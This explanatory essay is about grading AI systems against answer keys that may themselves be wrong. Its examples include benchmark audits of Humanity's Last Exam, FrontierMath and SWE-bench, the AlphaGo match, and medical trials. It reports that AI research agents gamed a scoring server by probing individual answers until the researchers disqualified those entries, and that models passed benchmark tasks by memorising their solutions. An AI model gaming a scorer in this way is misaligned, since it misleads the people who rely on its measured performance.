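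A learner doesn't have to be larger than its teacher to benefit. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a more limited learner can beat its teacher because it can't reproduce the teacher's noise, much as Goldberg's formulas couldn't reproduce a psychologist's lapses. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes a simplified network in which the learner's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the learner's to about a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which the learner doesn't improve on its teacher at all. All these results concern networks far simpler than a modern language model.

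*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to improve the learner's training by using signals from inside the weak teacher to estimate which of its answers to trust. It warns that a teacher's confident mistakes do the most damage on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The highest reported figure comes from AI agents that did the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models as teacher and learner and tested them on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But a method from the same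 project brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

The 97% also depended on a server that scored the agents' predictions against the true answers, which would not be available if nobody knew more than the learner. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever raised the score. Some even worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed. The researchers caught and disqualified those entries, but the legitimate ones also relied on the score.

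### Two learners that differ from their teacher equally often

A learner is likely to outperform its teachers when the teachers' errors are mostly independent, when the better-informed teachers answer more of the questions, or when the learner already knows things that the teachers don't. To outperform them, it has to differ from them on some questions, but a bad learner may differ from them just as often.

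The three teachers are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. We can compare one of them with two learners. The first learner gives the majority answer of the three teachers. The second copies only the teacher we are comparing, but gives the opposite answer on a random 21% of questions.

| | Follows the majority | Copies one teacher, with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the teacher | 21% | 21% |
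| Learner right, teacher wrong | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| Teacher right, learner wrong | 6.3% | 14.7% |
| Learner's accuracy | 78.4% | 61.6% |

Both learners would score 79% if graded against her answers. One is better than she is and the other is worse, but a grader can tell which is which only by finding out who was right on the questions where their answers differ from hers.

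## Re-examining the answers on which system and key differ

The most direct way to find out who was right is to give the disputed questions to experts who had no part in either answer and don't know which answer is the system's. Of the two learners in the last example, the one that follows the majority is right in 70% of its disputes with the teacher, and the other in only 30%. Experts who judged 50 disputes correctly would side with the better learner about 35 times. If the learner and teacher were equally good, the chance of the experts siding with the learner at least 35 times would be only about 3 in 1,000. A few dozen correctly judged disputes are therefore enough to tell these two learners apart.

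### How to run a blind re-examination

The grader starts by collecting every disputed item, or a random sample if there are too many to review. Choosing only disputes where the system's answer looks promising would bias the result in the system's favor.

Next, the grader hides where the answers came from. The two answers should appear in random order and in the same format, because an expert may recognise a language model by its style. Having each expert work out an answer before seeing these two is safer still, since a plausible answer is hard to ignore after reading it.

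The experts also need something the people who wrote the key lacked, such as more time, a further test or better tools. Otherwise they may well repeat the key's mistakes. The breast pathologists could not agree on one of their biopsies until they saw stained sections.

The grader needs a rule for disputes that nobody can settle, written down before anyone knows which side it will favour. Suppose the experts side with the system in 35 of 80 disputes and with the key in 25, and leave 20 open. If the grader sets the open cases aside, the system leads by 10. Its true lead could be from −10 to +30, depending on who was right in those cases, and the grader should report that range.

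### Why it isn't enough to check the disputes

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items. The system and the key are each right on 900, and they are wrong together on 60.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 860 | 40 |
| System wrong | 40 | 60 |

The system matches the key on 920 items, so its first score is 92%. Fresh experts then settle all 80 disputes without a mistake and correct the 40 entries on which only the key was wrong. The system now matches the key on 960 items and scores 96%, although its true accuracy is still 90%. The experts never saw the 60 shared errors, which still count as correct answers. In general,

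score after correcting the disputes = true accuracy + share of items on which system and key are wrong in the same way

Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant analysis and have criticised it since the 1990s, when laboratories used it to compare new genetic tests for chlamydia with cell culture. If the new test was positive and the culture was negative, the laboratory ran a third test to decide between them. It didn't retest patients for whom the first two tests agreed, so an infection that both missed still counted as a correct negative.

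A review of this kind can't lower the system's score, which rises by a point each time the experts side with the system and otherwise stays the same. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only their image model's apparent mistakes, so some of the answers still counted as correct may be errors that the model shared with the key.

Re-examining the disputed items shows whether the system or the key is more accurate. The two get the same credit wherever they agree, so only the disputed items can separate their scores. Here each is right on 40 disputed items, so they are equally accurate. The old key also scores 96% against the corrected key. However, the disputed items alone can't show how accurate either one is.

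A key corrected in this way is also unfair to other systems. Suppose a second system is right on 930 items, including 50 of the 60 that the first system and the key both got wrong. The corrected key still has the wrong answer to those 60, so the second system loses 50 points for correct answers and gains 10 for wrong ones. It scores 89% to the first system's 96%, although it is more accurate.

The remedy is to also re-examine a random sample of the agreed items, mixed in with the disputes so that the experts can't tell them apart. If they check 200 of the 920 agreed items, they should find about 13 wrong answers, or 6.5%. That suggests about 60 errors among all 920, which brings the estimate of the system's accuracy back to 90%, give or take 3 points. Including the 80 disputes, the experts check 280 items instead of 1,000. A much smaller sample would help little, because even if 50 agreed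 items were all right, as many as 6% of the others could plausibly be wrong.

### An exam made of questions that models had failed

Test organisers can also choose questions because models disagree with the proposed answers. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes every answer as unambiguous and easy to verify. But the organisers wanted questions that the leading models of the time could not answer, and Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, traces many of the exam's errors to that selection rule.

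Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. If a filter then drops every question where the models' answer matches the key, it will keep 190 of the sound questions. It will also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

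FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked all 321 of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, using outside experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. By Ríos's account, published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse didn't select questions by how models had answered them, so its choice of questions didn't inflate the error rate. The rate may be different in other subjects.

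*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a later audit of the whole exam by a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the written solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, to show reviewers where the models' answers differed most from the key. Alibaba's own experts then made the decisions, and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, and the in-house experts approved 1,143 revised versions. The remaining 689 questions stayed in the set, marked as uncertain, with a note of the expertise needed to settle each one.

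Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on all the text-only questions, and then on only the ones whose text or answer had changed.

| Model | All, original key | All, revised | Changed questions, original key | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
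| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The order of the models stayed the same, but their scores rose by 8 to 12 points. Since the gain came from the changed questions, we can infer from the two sets of figures that these questions made up roughly a quarter of the total.

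After revision, the models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole, for two likely reasons. First, the exam's filter admitted sound questions only if they were hard, but it could admit an easy question if the answer in the key was wrong. Second, the reviewers knew what the models had answered and may have accepted mistakes that several models shared. Any such mistake is now in the key and raises the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues write that the models' answers served only as supporting evidence. Having the revised answers checked by experts who had seen neither the old key nor the models' answers would show how much each reason contributes.

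One of their corrections depends on whether the question is about theory or practice. The question concerns a way of speeding up language models in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers for the same calculation. The new answer is exactly 100%, which is what the algorithm implies in theory. An engineer who has watched the method run could defend the old answer, so the clearer fault may be that the question didn't specify theory or practice.

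### Mathematics problems that no model could solve

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, written by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined more than 100 runs by various models on Tiers 1 to 3, which exclude the hardest, research-level problems in Tier 4. It found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. When the benchmark was released, Epoch had estimated that 7% of problems contained errors. It now cautiously assumed 10% and concluded that about 20% of problems were probably too hard for the models of the day.

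The true error rate was about four times as high. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before any new scores came out. The corrected version came out on June 12. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350.

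If the answer key for a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong on every attempt. A hundred failures therefore don't show whether the problem is too hard or the key is mistaken. The model's actual answers are more informative, because a model that can't solve a problem will usually give a variety of wrong answers. If it keeps giving the same answer, and other models give it too, the key is worth rechecking, although the models may share an error.

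Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores are higher on the new version and that the ranking of models is similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the time, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Some of the difference between these scores and those from 2025 comes from the better key rather than from better models.

### Programming tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, and its answer key is a set of small programs that test the AI system's work. Each task comes from a real fault that someone reported and fixed in a public software project. The system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its repair counts as correct only if it passes the tests, which the system can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

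OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company returned to the benchmark and audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for more than the task had asked. In one task, the bug report described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix that had dealt with three.

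The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and nobody audited the other 362. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. Even so, a system that failed those 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best models had reached. Flawed tasks may therefore explain much of what looked like a limit on the models.

But not all the errors counted against the models. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the report didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 and rival models from Anthropic and Google had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. Reviewers who examined only failures would count such passes as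 evidence of skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on that set's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter read the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken overall.

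OpenAI published no corrected scores, but its figures imply that models were passing many broken tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 105 of them must have been on broken tasks, or at least 56 using the AI agents' count of 200 broken tasks. Some of these models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Other tests were too easy and would pass a partial repair. The engineers named that as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents, so the agents were less likely to report the kind of fault that raises AI systems' scores.

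### Developers who audit the tests their models fail

A developer benefits when a test that its models fail turns out to be faulty, and three of these audits came from developers or relied on their models' failures. The SWE-bench Verified audit, for example, covered only tasks that o3 struggled with. The auditors could therefore find faults in the tasks that explained o3's failures, but they had little chance of finding successes it didn't deserve. They also didn't review tasks that only rival models struggled with.

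The published findings are still hard to dismiss as excuses. Anyone can check that the name get_annotation appears in the test but not in the report. OpenAI also disclosed that its own model had memorised solutions, and it did not use the audit to claim a higher score, although dropping a test does spare a developer from reporting slow progress on it. Alibaba's own Qwen3 Max gained 8.2 points from the revision, while the rival models in the results gained between 7.8 and 11.5. This is some evidence against favouritism, but it can't rule out errors that all the models share.

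FrontierMath has a different conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 with their solutions. Epoch kept the rest to itself and compared results on the two groups. On problems whose solutions OpenAI had, its GPT-5.4 Pro did better than on the others in Tiers 1 to 3 (52% compared with 42%) but worse in Tier 4 (25% compared with 55%), and neither difference was statistically significant. After the corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new Tier 4, well behind Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

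Other safeguards apply to the reviewers. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers had to form their own view of a task before they saw the automated analysis, which protected them from copying its conclusions. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of them. Either the filter was very good or the engineers were quick to find fault, and a batch of unflagged tasks would have shown which. OpenAI could have improved its earlier audit in the same way, by mixing 100 of the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably with the 138 that it didn't, without telling the engineers which were which. It would then have learned how often they call a task faulty when a model passes it.

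## Judging by outcomes instead of expert opinion

Even a well-run re-examination ends with an expert's judgment, and the new experts may share the old ones' mistakes. An outcome is a later event that shows which answer was right, whatever the experts think. The clearest outcomes come from games, where the rules determine who has won.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 baffled experts. One commentator called it "a very strange move" and another thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room for a while, then took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. A grader who used the commentators' first opinions as the answer key would have given the move a 0.

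AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move, according to Google Arts & Culture. Google DeepMind explains that the program first trained on thousands of expert games, then played thousands more against versions of itself. It learned how people play from the expert games and was rewarded for winning the later ones. It could therefore predict that people would avoid a move and still choose that move itself.

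AlphaGo won the game, but that is only weak evidence that move 37 was good. Suppose the move raised its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A win would then be only 1.1 times as likely after that move as after an ordinary one. AlphaGo may also have been ahead already. The Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* reports that Lee said afterwards he had never felt he was leading. To judge the move, someone would have to play on from the same position many times, using move 37 in half the games and the commentators' choice in the other half. With 2,000 games of each kind, a difference of 5 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

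A move that people are unlikely to play isn't necessarily good, and the rest of the match shows that single moves are hard to judge even when the results are known. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee made a move that AlphaGo had also given a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played. Go professionals generally consider that move the turning point, but an AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that decisive moves in Go are usually hard to identify. In the fifth game, which AlphaGo won, it made an early move that looked like a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says only that this move "could have been" creative and effective.

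The final score of 4–1 is better evidence of the players' relative strength than of the quality of any move. Every game had an undisputed winner, but with only five games, AlphaGo would have won at least four about 19% of the time even if the two had been equally strong.

### What makes an outcome a good judge

An outcome can settle a disagreement between a system and experts if it meets three conditions:

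- It is independent of the experts' opinion. A second doctor's diagnosis doesn't qualify if she read the first doctor's report before making it.
- Someone observes it for all the cases, or at least for a fair sample of them. If only the patients whom doctors worried about get a test, the results say little about the others.
- It measures what matters. A hospital that wants to know who is ill can't rely on a record of who spent the most on treatment.

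An outcome that can be measured without expert opinion, such as a patient's total medical bills, can still be the wrong thing to measure. Mullainathan (2021) describes an algorithm that predicted patients' use of health care as a substitute for their health. Black patients in the United States use less care than equally ill white patients, partly because they have worse access to it, so an algorithm that predicts use accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

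A win at Go meets all three conditions. Medical outcomes often fail at least one, but they can still reveal mistakes that experts would never find by consulting one another.

### Using patients' pain to grade knee X-rays

Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that damages the joint, from 0 to 4 based on an X-ray. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause could be something outside the knee, such as stress, or something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

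In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by training a model on patients' own reports of pain. The data covered 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. At several visits over four years, they had their knees X-rayed and answered questions about pain in each knee, which gave a score from 0 (worst) to 100. The model learned to predict this score from the X-ray alone. During training, the researchers also had it predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. The experts therefore had some influence on the model. The researchers tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not trained on.

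Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained about 9% of the gap. Among patients with the same score from the model, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model explained 43%. The model also explained more of two other gaps in pain than the grade did.

| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by the model |
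|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Incomes below $50,000 and others | 16% | 32% |
| People without a college degree and others | 8% | 30% |

The model was less impressive at predicting a particular person's pain. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. But adding the grade to the model's score did not detectably improve the predictions.

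The model explained more of the racial gap when its training patients were more diverse. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did. It explained 4.9 times as much, on average, when trained on sets of the same size that included Black patients.

Many people with badly worn knees feel little pain, and many with healthy-looking knees feel a lot, so pain is not a direct measure of damage. The study shows that the X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out. It doesn't show that the radiologists graded the damage wrongly, because they were asked to grade what they could see of the joint, not to predict how much it hurt.

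That information might still have little to do with the knee. For example, a model could detect from an X-ray that a patient is heavy or poor, and predict more pain for that reason. Pierson and colleagues found that their model predicted pain better than the grade among patients of the same race or similar income, and they found no sign that it relied on body weight. Patients with worse scores from the model were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, after adjusting for their pain at the start. Radiologists' grades of these patients' knees also got slightly worse over time, which is some evidence that the model had detected real damage. The researchers could not identify which features of the knee the model was using.

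The objection matters most when doctors decide on treatment. If hospitals used the model's score instead of the grade to help decide who could have a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. But the study doesn't show whether surgery would relieve those patients' pain. Finding out would take a trial in which some of the patients whom only the model identified had surgery and others didn't.

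### The MASAI trial

The largest completed trial of this kind in cancer screening has an outcome that doesn't depend on what patients report. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), took place in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard method or to one that used an AI program called Transpara.

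The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, and radiologists were told to look at these marks only after reading the image themselves. Radiologists always made the final decision, so the trial compared radiologists with and without AI support.

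*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening, all confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. The trial's main outcome took longer because it was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that outcome in January 2026. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from its published rates.

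| | With AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in cancers found.

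Interval cancers are a better test of whether screening misses dangerous tumours, but the result for them is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial does not establish that AI support reduced them. The trial's designers set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

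Some news reports claimed more than the trial showed. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (those found between screening appointments), but the trial can't rule out that the difference was due to chance. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* misreports this as 12% fewer aggressive cancers and treats it as evidence that the program spots tumours people miss. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present those figures only as descriptions.

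A bigger trial could narrow the uncertainty. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a trial of nearly 700,000 women. If half of them had AI support and the rates were the same as in Sweden, there would be about 540 interval cancers in one group and 620 in the other, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

### Why finding more cancers may not be better

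Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. The diagnosis is correct, because the tissue meets the definition of cancer. But the patient may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without any benefit.

Suppose that among 1,000 women, five have a dangerous cancer and three have a harmless one. Two radiologists find four of the dangerous cancers and one of the harmless ones. One AI program helps them find the fifth dangerous cancer, and another helps them find a second harmless one. Either program raises the number of cancers found from five to six, and the laboratory confirms all six. A grader who looks only at detection can't tell which program helps patients. The difference appears later, when the dangerous cancer that the second program missed makes someone ill.

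Nobody can observe overdiagnosis in a single patient, because once doctors remove a tumour, they can't find out what it would have done. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing groups, and their estimates vary. A British review led by Michael Marmot put it at 19% of the breast cancers diagnosed in women invited to screening, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening*. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports that a later English study reached a more favourable conclusion. The difference comes partly from methods, such as how long researchers follow women after screening stops and whether they count in situ cancers.

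An in situ cancer is one that has not spread into the surrounding tissue. The most common kind in the breast, ductal carcinoma in situ, makes up 15% to 25% of breast cancer diagnoses, and most cases never become invasive, according to Delaloge, Khan and colleagues (2024). In the MASAI trial, radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI support and 45 without it. If the 23 extra cases had been about to cause symptoms, fewer in situ cancers should have appeared later in the group screened with AI support. The trial's figures imply seven later cases in that group and four in the other. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but they show no sign that finding the extra cases prevented later ones within two years.

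The grades of these cancers are more reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found only three low-grade cases of ductal carcinoma in situ in each group, so the extra cases were all intermediate or high grade, and high-grade cases are more likely to become invasive. ScienceBlog's statement that some of the extra cases were low-grade doesn't fit these counts.

Most of the extra cancers (53 of 76) were already invasive. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, points out that most of these were also small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But in either case we would expect the extra tumours to be small and not to have spread. Of the 53 invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Screening found about the same number of tumours larger than 20 mm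 in both groups.

The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening doesn't settle the question either. That share is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI support, the share of cancers found at screening was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. If AI support had prevented no interval cancers, the share would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%, well above the 73.8% in the other group. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and harmless cancers raise the share as much as dangerous ones do.

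Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, and the women in their group had 11 fewer interval cancers. Allowing for chance, most of the other 65 or so cancers would either have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. Further rounds of screening can help distinguish these possibilities. If the program mainly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds, and the two groups' totals should move closer together. If it found harmless cancers, the gap should remain. This comparison will work only while the other group is screened without the program, because the program would find harmless cancers in that group too.

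Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Live Science's *A second set of eyes* that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute for deaths from breast cancer. It is closer to what matters than the number of cancers found, and it is available years sooner than mortality figures. But the trial has not yet shown that AI support saves lives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, lists the lack of long-term outcomes among the trial's limitations.

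### Patients whom nobody tested

MASAI also shows a problem with outcomes that depend on experts' decisions. The program put about 1.2% of the women in its group in an extra-high risk category, and radiologists called back only 38.9% of them. The rest, about 400 women, had no further tests at that point. Some of those flags were obvious false alarms, but others may have pointed to cancers that the radiologists didn't recognise, and a grader with only the test results couldn't tell which were which.

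Even if the test results are completely objective, the answer key still depends on the experts' opinion, because they decide which patients get tested and only those patients have an entry. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department with symptoms that could mean a heart attack. Doctors test 200 of them and find a blocked artery in 40. A model using only the patients' records flags 100 as high risk.

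| | Patients | With a blocked artery |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and tested | 60 | 24 |
| Flagged but not tested | 40 | unknown |
| Not flagged but tested | 140 | 16 |
| Neither flagged nor tested | 760 | unknown |

The grader wants to know what share of the 100 flagged patients had a blocked artery. If she ignores the 40 untested patients, the answer is 24 out of 60, or 40%. If she counts them as healthy because nobody diagnosed them, it is 24 out of 100, or 24%. The true share could be anywhere from 24% to 64%, depending on how many of the 40 had a blocked artery.

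Counting untested patients as healthy is especially unfair to a system that is more accurate than the doctors. Its most valuable flags are on sick patients whom the doctors sent home untested, and this method marks all of these flags as mistakes. A second model that flagged only the 60 tested patients would score 40% and look far better, although it might only be predicting whom doctors will test.

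Ignoring the untested patients can be unfair in the other direction. A doctor can see whether a patient looks pale or is in obvious pain, and may have had a good reason not to test someone whose records looked alarming. If so, the 40 untested patients were healthier than the 60 tested ones, and 40% is too high.

One remedy is to follow the untested patients and see what happens to them. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) did this for patients whom emergency doctors might have tested for heart attacks. It compared the doctors' decisions with a model's estimate of each patient's risk. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and those patients did not benefit. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of them later had serious heart problems or died. If the doctors had skipped those tests because of reassuring signs missing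 from the records, the untested patients should have done well.

Follow-up has gaps too. A patient with a blocked artery may have no symptoms for years, or may go to a different hospital. A patient may also die of something else, or the doctor may have decided not to test because the patient was too frail for treatment. A bad outcome in an untested patient is therefore evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't prove that testing would have helped.

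Researchers can address this by using chance differences in how often doctors test. Suppose some shifts test 10 of every 40 flagged patients and others test 30, and patients arrive during one or the other by chance. The two groups of patients should then be about equally ill. If the shifts that test more find eight more patients with blocked arteries, then 8 of the 20 additional patients they tested were ill, or 40%. This comparison still doesn't show how many of the 10 patients left untested by even those shifts were ill. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts in a similar way, and the results supported both of their findings. Chan and colleagues used the same kind of chance assignment to separate radiologists' skill from their thresholds.

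The most direct remedy is to choose at random which of the flagged patients get a test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, that did this. The researchers invited women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan, which can reveal tumours that a mammogram doesn't show, or no extra scan. The MRI scans found about 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations. A grader who used the radiologists' decisions as the answer key would have counted the AI's flags on the women with these cancers as false alarms.

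MRI can also overdiagnose, so finding more cancers isn't enough to show a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore advanced cancer over 27 months, which covers interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. Finding harmless tumours can't lower the number of these cancers. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had MRI. This is much stronger evidence than the extra detections, because the women without MRI show what happens when nobody acts on the program's warning.

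Random testing means scanning some people who turn out to be healthy and, at least for a time, not scanning others who are ill. It is easiest to justify when experts don't know whether the system's flags are worth following, or when there aren't enough scanners for everyone.

### Forecasts

Selective labels are less of a problem in forecasting, because an election has a winner whether or not anyone predicted it. The experts' opinions seldom affect the result, and if the question is well chosen, the event is exactly what the user wants to know about. But a forecast is usually a probability, and a single event can't show that a probability was right.

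Graders therefore score many forecasts and take the average. The most common method is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the earlier example, five analysts gave a company a 30% chance of default and an AI system gave it 55%. If the company defaults, the analysts score 0.49 and the system about 0.20. If it doesn't, the analysts score 0.09 and the system about 0.30.

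The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same for every forecaster, and the first part is smallest when p equals q. Simpler rules can reward dishonesty. If graders used the plain distance between p and o, a forecaster who believed the chance was 30% could lower their expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by saying 0%.

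Suppose the analysts are right that companies like this one default 30% of the time. Their average advantage over the system is then 0.0625 per company, but scores vary so much between companies that a grader would need more than 50 companies to be reasonably sure of the advantage. She would need many more if a recession could make them all default together, and she would have to wait two years for the results.

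Testing a system on past events avoids the wait, but a language model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, prevents this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. It compares language models with ordinary members of the public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after adjusting for how hard the questions were (lower scores are better). Several models had already overtaken the public's median forecast. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

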